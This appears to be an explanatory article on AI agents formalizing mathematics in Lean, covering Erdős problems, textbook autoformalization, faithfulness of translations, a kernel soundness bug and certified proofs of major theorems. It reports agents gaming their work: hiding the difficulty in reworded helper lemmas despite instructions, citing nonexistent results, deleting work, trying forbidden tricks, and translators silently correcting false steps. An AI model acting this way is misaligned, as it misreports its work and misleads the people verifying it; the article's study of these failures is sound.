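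The proof uses the fact that the ratio of 3ᵏ to 4ᵐ can be made as close to 1 as one likes. The last k digits of a number in A contribute at most half of 3ᵏ, and the last m digits of a number in B contribute at most a third of 4ᵐ. Together they cover at most about five-sixths of the distance to the next multiple of 3ᵏ, which leaves gaps. Each move to a suitable larger scale therefore lowers the share of numbers that are sums by at least 1%, and repeating this brings the share as close to zero as one likes.

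### Nine Erdős problems out of 353

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full-featured agent on all 353 Erdős problems that volunteers had stated in Lean by early February 2026. It solved nine, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each. Experts then confirmed that each Lean statement matched the original problem.

Some of the nine are more impressive than others. Two are parts of problem 12, posed in 1970, and the answer to the second part implies the answer to the first. Several mathematicians had published partial results on it, but after the solution appeared, it turned out that a small change to a construction in the original paper would have been enough. Problem 846 also follows from an earlier argument by three mathematicians, and the solved version of problem 26 is a generalization that Erdős never posed.

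One of the solutions is short enough to give here. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N such that, however one colours the numbers from 1 to N red and blue, some k equally spaced numbers have the same colour. A question from 1981 asks whether the difference W(k + 1) − W(k) grows without limit. The agent proved that the difference is at least k:

- Start with a colouring of the first W(k) − 1 numbers that has no k equally spaced numbers of one colour. Add k more numbers one at a time, colouring each red unless that would create k + 1 equally spaced red numbers, and otherwise blue.
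- This only fails if the next number, n, would complete both a red sequence with spacing d and a blue sequence with spacing e. Each sequence must already include one of the added numbers, so d and e are both at most k − 1.
- Now go back from n by d × e. This is e steps along the red sequence and d steps along the blue one, so the same number would have to be both red and blue, which is impossible.

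The cost of a few hundred dollars doesn't include what the team spent on the 344 problems the agent didn't solve, where it could run for up to 3,000 sessions before stopping. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding the solvable problems was a significant expense.

They also looked at the most promising unfinished proofs for a sample of the failures. Often the agent had moved the whole difficulty into one helper lemma, which slightly reworded the theorem and ended in `sorry`. It kept doing this even when told not to. In other cases it left a lemma unproved, citing it as a known result that didn't exist. Some of the prose proofs submitted to First Proof had the same faults, but experts had to find them by reading, whereas in Lean the remaining `sorry` shows where the gap is.

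### How the basic agent compared

The team chose the full-featured agent because simpler ones had done poorly on competition problems during planning. Afterwards they ran the basic agent 100 times on each of the nine solved problems, and it solved them all. The basic agent cost two to five times as much as the full-featured one on problems 125 and 138 (the latter is about van der Waerden numbers), but only about half as much on the rest.

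The comparison covers only problems the full-featured agent had already solved. The basic agent might have solved some of the other 344, or it might have solved fewer than nine if it had started from the whole list. Still, the model clearly contributed most of the ability, because the basic agent solved none of the nine with smaller Gemini models, and AlphaProof solved none by itself.

Later projects have kept the agent simple. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes an agent with only three tools: a command line, a text editor, and a tool that reports the remaining time and tokens (the units of text a model processes). The main test also limits spending to $50 per conjecture. Epoch AI has a benchmark in which a model must prove an open conjecture or its negation in Lean. This allows a much wider range of problems than benchmarks that require an object a program can check, such as a graph.

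Other groups obtained a proof in prose and then formalized it. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems in January, and Aristotle translated the proofs into Lean. Mathematicians generally regard these problems as relatively easy. In a study of 700 problems, Google's Aletheia solved four open ones on its own. On 1 August, OpenAI released solutions by Astra, then an unreleased model, to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with Lean proofs.

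### Problems that were stated wrongly

When an agent solves a problem in Lean, the Lean statement may differ from the problem people had in mind. Tsoukalas and colleagues report finding several misstatements through the agent's solutions, including in Erdős problem 125 and part of problem 741. Both problems concern the "density" of a set, and the first Lean versions used natural density, which exists only if the share of numbers up to N that are in the set approaches a limit as N grows. The agent's solutions to these versions drew attention to the ambiguity. The problem statements now specify lower density in one case and upper density in the other, and the agent solved the corrected versions too.

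The agent also solved the wrong version of a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems. It solved the problem for functions with real values, but Green explained that he had meant complex values. The agent couldn't immediately prove that version, so the researchers searched numerically for a counterexample and found a candidate. They stated it in Lean, and the agent proved that it is a counterexample. In all three cases, solving the wrong problem was useful because it led someone to reread the statement.

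The team ran a second test on the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which includes many unproved conjectures. This time Gemini also wrote the Lean statements, translating 500 conjectures it picked from 2,649 open ones. A Lean update made eight unusable, leaving 492. As a safeguard, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the sequence's correct opening terms. For example, one sequence counts the nonempty subsets of {1, …, n} whose average is a whole number, so the definition should give 1, 2 and 5 for the first three values of n.

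This catches many bad definitions, but a conjecture can be misstated even when its definitions are correct. The team therefore also reviewed the results by hand and counted only the 44 proofs whose conjectures were correctly stated and previously unproved.

### Textbooks in weeks

Researchers worked on autoformalization for years before it was practical for long texts. In 2014 Josef Urban, one of the first to work on it, guessed that it would take 25 years. It arrived sooner because coding agents could work for hours on a large set of files while a proof checker reported each mistake.

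The early projects needed a lot of human help. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. announced that its agent Gauss had finished a Lean proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among large numbers. Gauss wrote about 25,000 lines in three weeks, but people had planned the proof and had worked on the project since early 2024. Gauss later formalized Maryna Viazovska's proof of the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions, again with human help, and Math Inc. then moved on to the 24-dimensional case.

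Urban (2026), in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, used a much simpler setup. He gave OpenAI's Codex a standard topology textbook and a little-known proof assistant called Megalodon, with a basic library that someone else had written. Whenever the screen hadn't changed for a minute, a script typed in the same short prompt telling Codex to reread its rules and keep working. Urban estimates that it did this between 1,000 and 2,000 times. Between 22 December and 4 January, Codex wrote about 130,000 lines, for about $100 in subscription fees.

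Urban himself worked mostly on the rules, which had reached their 14th version. One rule forbids throwing away useful work, because the agent had once deleted 9,000 lines, more than a day's output. Another forbids it to keep looking for easy things to prove. When Urban ordered the agent to finish Urysohn's lemma, a major theorem, and do nothing else, it began trying tricks that the rules normally forbade. He told it to follow the rules again, and it finished a 3,000-line proof by the end of the year. The agent also sometimes wrote a placeholder or a special case instead of a proper definition. Urban considered this dangerous, because the agent could later build on the temporary definition as if it were final.

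Urban's version covered a large part of the book but still had gaps. A few months later, *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reported a version in another proof assistant that covered all 39 sections with no gaps. About 83% of the interaction with the agent was automatic, and people stepped in mainly to correct recurring problems, such as the agent choosing only the easy goals.

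In *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026), Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues at Meta used 30,000 Claude Opus 4.5 agents to formalize a graduate textbook in Lean. The textbook covers algebraic combinatorics and is more than 500 pages long. The agents worked in parallel on shared files. The researchers estimate that the computing cost no more than paying human experts to do the same job. Meta's Atlas project also formalizes mathematical texts on a large scale, according to *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026).

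The Kepler proof is a useful comparison:

| Project | Lines | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture, written by people | 500,000 | About 20 work-years |
| Prime number theorem, finished by Gauss | About 25,000 | 3 weeks |
| Topology textbook in Megalodon, incomplete | About 130,000 | 2 weeks |
| Same textbook in Isabelle, complete | 85,472 | 24 active days |
| Combinatorics textbook in Lean | 130,000 | 1 week |

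The Kepler team wrote about 25,000 lines per work-year, so 130,000 lines would have taken them about five work-years. This comparison is very rough, but an agent still did in weeks, with occasional supervision, what would have taken specialists years. The comparison is rough partly because the Kepler proof was new and unusually difficult, whereas the textbooks explain well-understood material in detail. Line counts are also a poor measure of mathematical content. For example, the complete Isabelle version of the topology book is much shorter than the incomplete Megalodon one.

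Agents can also translate recent research into Lean. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports about 27,000 lines of Lean that prove seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems. The input was the text of each paper and a separate file with the exact statements to prove. Some projects still relied on experts. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) mentions a result in mathematical physics that one mathematician formalized by guiding an agent for ten days.

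### How a false step becomes a true theorem

If agents write the statements as well as the proofs, Lean's kernel can accept every proof even when a statement has been mistranslated. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *FaithformBench*. They took a correct step from a solution to a competition problem and made it false by changing 45 to 51. Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, translated the false step into a provable statement.

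The step involved the equation 3ˣ = 5. A simplified version with the same numbers shows what can happen. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 5, or 45, so it is false that 3ˣ⁺² = 51. Here are two ways to state the false claim in Lean:

```lean
theorem step_real (x : ℝ) (h : (3:ℝ)^x = 5) : (3:ℝ)^(x+2) = 51 := sorry

theorem step_nat (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51 := sorry
```

In the first, x is a real number. An x of about 1.46 satisfies the hypothesis but not the conclusion, so the statement is false and nobody can replace the `sorry` with a proof. In the second, x is a natural number, so the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. None of them equals 5, so no x satisfies the hypothesis, and the theorem is true whatever its conclusion, even 3ˣ⁺² = 52. Kimina made x a real number when it translated the correct step and a natural number when it translated the false one.

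Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. Someone using Lean to look for mistakes in a model's reasoning will miss any that the translator corrects first. To measure how often this happens, the researchers took thousands of reasoning steps, altered each one to make it false, and had eight systems translate both versions. They then ran an automated prover on the translations. If it proves the translation of a false step, or disproves the translation of a correct one, the translation is almost certainly wrong.

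All four specialized translators often silently corrected false steps, and the ones that did best on correct steps did this most. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less. The method needs no human graders, but it gives only a minimum for the number of errors. For example, a system that translated every correct step as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

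Mistakes can also come from the order of words. The extreme value theorem states that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set, such as a closed interval, has a maximum, meaning there is an x such that, for every y, f(y) ≤ f(x). *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a Lean version with "there is an x" and "for every y" swapped, so that for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x). This is true of any function, since x can be y itself. Another version leaves out "nonempty", which makes the theorem false. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements.

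### Compiling and meaning the same thing

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested systems on translating 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if Lean compiled it and two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Human reviewers agreed with this rule in 54 of 59 randomly chosen cases. In eight systems, the share of statements that compiled was 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points higher than the share accepted.

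| System | Compiled | Accepted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with Lean's error messages | 89.4% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages, search and a draft translation | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

With Lean's error messages, GPT-5.2 produced 127 faithful translations, up from 45 without them, but the number that compiled and failed the faithfulness test also rose, from 9 to 76. An agent that keeps editing until the code compiles may end up with a different theorem. Human reviewers checked all 67 rejected translations from the agent with all the tools and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

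One of these errors comes from a convention in Mathlib. The textbook states that if a nonempty set of square matrices is closed under products and inverses, it contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse to be the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the hypotheses of the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean version is false. One human reviewer and one of the two models gave this translation 10 out of 10.

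The gaps for the two newest models are misleading. Zhang and colleagues had other models review all 54 rejected translations from these two, and the reviewers classed only four as real errors. In most of the rest, GPT-5.2 had rejected a correct but unusual translation, or the textbook's own statement was defective. This is expected when a system improves but its judge doesn't. Suppose a judge gets 10% of faithful translations wrong and 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of a system's translations are unfaithful, 79% of the judge's rejections are correct. If only 1% are unfaithful, 8% of the rejections are correct.

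The newest models are clearly much better at this, but their true error rate is still unknown. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, one of the reviewing models was Claude Opus 5.5 itself, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. A small error rate matters more in a large project. The combinatorics textbook has 5,900 Lean declarations (definitions, lemmas and theorems), so an error rate of 1% would mean 59 unfaithful ones. An unfaithful definition can change the meaning of everything that uses it, whereas an unfaithful lemma in the middle of a proof does no harm if the final theorem is right.

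Researchers try to prevent such errors partly through instructions. The prompt in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) forbids the agent from weakening a conclusion, adding a hypothesis or choosing definitions that make the theorem trivially true. If the faithful statement is too hard to prove, the agent must leave the gap and report it, because "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem." Instructions like these have a mixed record, since some agents kept hiding the difficulty in a helper lemma. A person who knows the mathematics still has to read the definitions and the main statements.

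### A mathematician's own papers

Checking a model's formalization can take little training. Taylor attended a Lean course in autumn 2025, missed several lectures, and was "likely the *worst* student in the class", but about ten hours of classes were enough to check later that models had formalized Taylor's research papers correctly. In February 2026 a co-author suggested using models to formalize their joint work, and within a month two of their papers were in Lean. More than a dozen colleagues have since done the same.

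Taylor lets the model write the Lean code with little human input when the goal is to find out quickly whether a theorem is correct. When the goal is to explore the structure of a proof or a whole field, a person guides the definitions and statements, and the model fills in the rest. Taylor has also published instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow.

Formalization can start long before a paper is finished. A typical paper of more than 100 pages on partial differential equations has five or six nearly independent parts, such as the linear theory and the energy estimates, that have to fit together at the end. Taylor and co-authors use Lean to set up "checkpoints". Once Lean has checked one part, they can rely on it and take bigger risks with the next.

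They also needed definitions that Mathlib didn't have, which had been a serious obstacle for AlphaProof in 2024. David Muñoz-Lahoz, one of Taylor's collaborators, used AI to build a Lean library for their field, Banach lattices, and it covered the core theory within two months. Another collaborator, Lukas Liehr, had never used Lean before March 2026 and has since produced several million lines of it. Taylor still thinks that people gain perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem by formalizing it themselves to Mathlib's standard, because they have to work out the best way to state it.

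## September to November 2026: famous theorems certified in Lean

Lean proofs of three of the best-known theorems in mathematics came out in autumn 2026, all written largely by language models. On 4 September, Anthropic released a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which Claude wrote 13 million lines of code. On 26 October, the company Axiom Math released a 43-million-line proof of the classification of finite simple groups. On 20 November, the number theorist Levent Alpöge posted a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Reading the shortest of these at one line a second, without stopping, would take five months.

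Nobody accepted the proofs by reading them. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, explained on his blog what to do instead, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He recommends asking four questions about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
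3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof depend on a fault in Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether a formal proof is valid?

Buzzard was writing after OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Some people concluded that the papers with Lean code must be right. Others thought the code meant little, because Lean's kernel had recently turned out to have a fault and AI agents are known to cheat. Buzzard thinks that Lean code is good evidence once somebody has answered the four questions, and that nobody had yet done so for many of OpenAI's papers.

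### Does the statement match the theorem?

Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Buzzard gives an example of how to get it wrong, equivalent to this one:

```lean
import Mathlib

def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The word `Prop` shows that the code states a claim without proving it. The claim is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the code, because a false statement can be well formed. A correct version has to require a, b and c to be positive.

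This mistake would at least stop anyone from proving the statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the statement required the equation to have no solutions for some n ≥ 3, instead of for every n ≥ 3, then a proof for n = 3 would be enough. Mathematicians proved that case in the eighteenth century, and Lean would certify that proof under the name Fermat's Last Theorem.

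A mathematician who knows Lean can spot either mistake in a one-line statement. Statements are much harder to read when they involve objects that Mathlib doesn't define. When Buzzard wrote his post, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions.

Sometimes the Lean theorem isn't meant to be the paper's main result. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees Lean code attached to a paper could easily assume that Lean has checked the result in the title.

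### 5,600 lines of definitions

The classification of finite simple groups has the hardest statement of the three to check. A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo. A cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, and doing any two in a row has the same effect as one of the 24. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, roughly as a whole number breaks down into primes. The classification lists all the finite simple groups. Each one either belongs to one of three kinds of infinite family (cyclic of prime order, alternating, or of Lie type) or is one of 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups.

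Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up roughly 15,000 pages, spread over more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which finished the Lean version in 24 days. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that the project exposed a problem in the published argument for one component, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. They proved that theorem a different way.

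The statement takes only a few lines of Lean, but it refers to every family and every sporadic group, and most of the sporadic groups aren't in Mathlib. Axiom's statement therefore uses definitions from Tau Ceti, a Lean library written by AI. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, and about 5,600 of those contain the definitions the statement relies on. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

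He thinks Axiom's proof is the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense because the theorem claims that the list is complete. If the definition of M₁₁, the smallest sporadic group, had a typo and described some other group, the real M₁₁ would be a finite simple group missing from the list. The statement would then be false, and no proof of it could exist.

However, this reasoning only protects against definitions that leave something out. If the definition of one family were too broad and included groups that don't belong, the statement would still be true, and it would be easier to prove because the proof would not have to rule those groups out. A definition broad enough to make the theorem trivial would probably have led to a much shorter proof, but a slightly broad one could go unnoticed.

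One way to test a definition is to prove known facts about what it defines. M₁₁ has 7,920 elements, so a definition that gives any other number is wrong. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) separately built 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proved each one's size and simplicity. Somebody could now prove in Lean that these groups are the same as Tau Ceti's. This would support both sets of definitions, though the other 11 sporadic groups would still need another check.

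### Does the code compile?

Compiling a library sends its proofs to the kernel, but a build without errors doesn't show that the main theorem was checked if the file containing it wasn't part of the build. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidelines for people who think they have proved something, includes a separate question about this.

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also shows how every piece of a proof can pass its check before anyone has compiled the whole. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that breaks a theorem into "cards". Each card contains one statement, and its proof can use the statements of certain other cards before anyone has proved them, so dozens of agents could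 work on different cards at once. They finished in 11 days and produced about six billion tokens of output.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes the run. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. Before agents started proving a card, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false statements early. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and a second found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. The lemma would have wasted the agents' time, but it couldn't have led to a false theorem, because they would still have had to prove it.

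At 10:01 pm on 17 August, the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem "Proved". This meant only that each of about 30,000 cards had a valid proof that assumed the statements of its child cards. If card A's proof had assumed card B's statement, and card B's proof had assumed card A's, both proofs could have been valid in this sense without either statement being true. One of the agents told the team that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

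The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 cards in the final proof outside the platform. The day after, they built everything as a single Lean project, which rules out circular arguments because a Lean theorem can only use theorems that come before it.

Anthropic then asked Buzzard to look at the code. He compiled it in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer, because AI-written code could in principle delete his files. His machine quickly ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there. Buzzard reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that this took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib.

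The proof follows Andrew Wiles's argument from the 1990s. A solution to the equation would give an unusual elliptic curve, and that curve would give a modular form (a highly symmetric function) of a kind that doesn't exist. Claude's version of this argument only works when n is a prime of at least 17. An earlier Lean proof covers all the odd primes below 37, along with many larger ones. Together they cover every odd prime, and Fermat proved the case n = 4. These cases are enough, because every n above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, and a solution for n gives one for each factor of n. A prose proof could easily leave a gap between cases like these, but Lean accepts the final theorem only if every case is covered.

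### Does the code prove that statement?

Even if a library compiles and its main theorem looks right, the terms in the theorem may not mean what the reader expects. Suppose that somewhere in the library an agent had defined its own `riemannZeta` function, which always equals 1. A theorem about its zeros could look exactly like the Riemann hypothesis but would be trivial, because the function has no zeros. A person reading millions of lines would be unlikely to find that definition.

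Comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for untrusted proofs, catches this by comparing the library's theorem with a separate file that imports only trusted definitions. Reservoir, Lean's package directory, lists the conditions that Comparator's guarantees depend on, including a working sandbox and a correct kernel. If the user also runs nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust, only one of nanoda and the kernel has to be correct.

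Both Anthropic and Buzzard ran comparator on the Fermat proof, and it passed. Anthropic also ran nanoda and derived Mathlib's own version of the theorem from Claude's. These checks confirm that the library proves Fermat's Last Theorem, but not that its other theorems state what their names suggest. For example, the results named after Mazur, Ribet and Wiles cover only the special cases the argument needs, and the project's documentation warns people not to cite them as the general theorems.

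Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was right, so he learned almost nothing new about Fermat's Last Theorem from the Lean version. He was much more impressed by what it showed about autoformalization.

Comparator has no access to any paper that comes with the code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen of a result about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. OpenAI had announced the result with both a written proof and a Lean proof. The two proofs don't correspond, so although the Lean proof can establish the theorem on its own, it can't show that the written argument is correct.

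### A false proof that two checkers accepted

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, and nobody has found an exception to the conjecture. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it, but it was wrong.

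de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what had happened. Lean lets users define new types of object, and these definitions can have parameters. For one complicated kind of definition, the kernel builds a simplified version and checks that instead. If the definition never used one of its parameters, the parameter was missing from the simplified version, so the kernel didn't check what the user had put there. A meaningless expression in that position could lead to a proof of `False`, and anything follows from `False`. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short example and reported it on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour later.

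Nanoda did check the parameter, but Kumar had used a slightly older version with an unrelated fault, which its developers had fixed about a week before the report. That version wrongly accepted the expression that Lean's kernel had failed to check. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's fault.

De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. It also gave little reason to doubt proofs written in the normal way. To reach the fault, somebody had to send a definition straight to the kernel, because the part of Lean that processes ordinary code would have rejected the expression. But the fault did matter for untrusted code. According to Lean's release notes, it could get a false proof past comparator unless the user also ran an up-to-date nanoda.

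Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, was unimpressed by the second checker. He wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 30 July 2026) that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Lean stores complete proofs so that other programs can check them. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first one breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. He blames Lean's design for putting so much into the kernel. Isabelle relies instead on a programming language that prevents any code outside its kernel from creating a theorem, so it doesn't need to store proofs. He adds that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

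De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, contains some contrary evidence. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used a model specialized in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for more mistakes. The model found several, and nanoda caught all of them. The faults came from a deliberate search and nobody had tried to pass off a false theorem, so this isn't quite what Paulson asked for, but it suggests that separately written checkers tend to have different faults. A checker is less useful if it copies another's code. A third checker, lean4lean, had taken its treatment of these definitions from the official kernel and had the same fault.

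Stored proofs also help with code that might be malicious. A user can export the proof as plain data and check it on another machine without running any of the author's code there. According to Lean's notes, some of that summer's other soundness bugs require malicious code to run alongside the kernel, so exporting the proof is enough to stop them. Others survive the export and call for a second checker.

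The risk that an agent might exploit a kernel fault instead of proving a theorem is so far hypothetical. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an agent try this in Lean without being asked.

### Hales's case for Lean's logic

Even a kernel with no bugs would be useless if its logic allowed a contradiction. Most mathematicians learn that their subject rests on set theory, but Lean uses type theory, so some doubt that a Lean proof counts as a proof in the usual sense. Hales, who cares most about the consistency and reliability of mathematics, argues that it does.

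Mathematicians developed type theory and modern set theory at about the same time, to avoid the same paradox. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Ernst Zermelo's axioms for set theory don't allow such a set to exist. Russell's own solution was type theory, where a definition like this is a syntax error.

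Hales also cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which gives translations in both directions between set theory and the calculus of inductive constructions, the kind of type theory that Lean uses. Anything provable in standard set theory can be translated into the calculus. One version of the calculus can be translated into set theory extended with the assumption that certain very large infinite sets exist. If this version allowed a proof that 2 = 5, translating the proof would produce a contradiction in the extended set theory, so someone who trusts the extended set theory has no reason to distrust this version of the calculus.

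Werner's version differs from Lean's in some details, but Mario Carneiro, who wrote lean4lean, later described how to interpret Lean's own logic in set theory. These results would not have prevented the Collatz bug, because they are about the logic, and a program can implement a consistent logic incorrectly.

### Checkers with soundness proofs

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the organization that maintains it, wanted a checker with a proof of its own soundness. On 30 July, during a summer off work, he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify every step of every check in set theory. This version could check a good part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use.

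A later program, con-leche, avoids the extra work because its proof covers every possible run. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they can all be interpreted in set theory so that every theorem is true. `False` isn't true under any interpretation, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it. The program is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

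The proof assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Checking con-leche's proof also requires Lean's official kernel, so one still has to trust that the kernel checked this proof correctly.

Another possible weakness is the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, because a bug there could make the program behave differently from the one in the proof. The first seL4 proof similarly assumed that the C compiler was correct. To address this, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved in Lean that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Con-ron uses a different compiler, which is very unlikely to have the same bug.

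By mid-October, Lean came with the proof checkers nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and users could run all four with one command. In this "paranoid" mode, Lean also runs a version of its own kernel that stops if something corrupts its memory, instead of risking a wrong answer. The main remaining problem is the size of Lean projects. One already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura says the current way of exporting proofs to other checkers won't work at that scale.

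### The Riemann hypothesis: Alpöge and Claude

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ(s). When the real part of s is greater than 1, ζ(s) equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend the function to all other complex numbers except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis implies the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

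By Alpöge's account, he and Claude had been working together for months. He had long known how mathematicians proved a similar statement for function fields, where polynomials play the role of whole numbers. A method due to Sergei Stepanov limits the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that vanishes at all of them with high multiplicity. If the polynomial has degree D and vanishes M times at each solution, there are at most D/M solutions. Mathematicians can test for multiplicity by differentiating, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number, so it was unclear how to apply the method to the original problem.

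Alpöge credits himself with the general direction. He had been trying to combine two different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding case of the real problem. Claude then suggested a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would serve the same purpose as one degree of multiplicity, and a sum over primes up to X would need a chain of about √X lifts. Alpöge says Claude far outpaced him near the end and had technical skills he lacked, particularly with the more complicated kinds of symmetric function. He and Claude formalized the argument together.

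This is one person's account, and Claude put together the timeline that accompanies it. We can't tell from it exactly who contributed what, but the correctness of the proof doesn't depend on that. Alpöge works at Anthropic, so it was useful that people elsewhere could check the result without relying on his description. He posted only the Lean code and no paper. According to Torres, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

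### Certifying the Riemann proof

The statement was the easiest part, because Mathlib already contained it and experts in both Lean and number theory had reviewed it. Slightly rearranged, it reads:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

For every complex number `s` where the zeta function is zero, the real part of `s` is 1/2, unless `s` is a negative even integer or 1. The exception for 1 is there because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, and the value Mathlib gives the zeta function at 1 has no mathematical significance.

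The statement also depends on Mathlib's definition of `riemannZeta`. Mathlib proves that this function equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, apart from its value at 1, so the definition must be right. The three theorems differ a great deal in how much someone has to read to be sure of the statement:

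| Theorem | Lean code | What the statement requires beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | Nothing |
| Finite simple groups | 43 million lines | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines | Nothing |

Andrew Sutherland at MIT was then the first to compile the code, followed by Simon DeDeo at Carnegie Mellon, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarizes. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof, so the result didn't depend on one person's machine. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes this and the remaining steps, and goes through Buzzard's questions in order.

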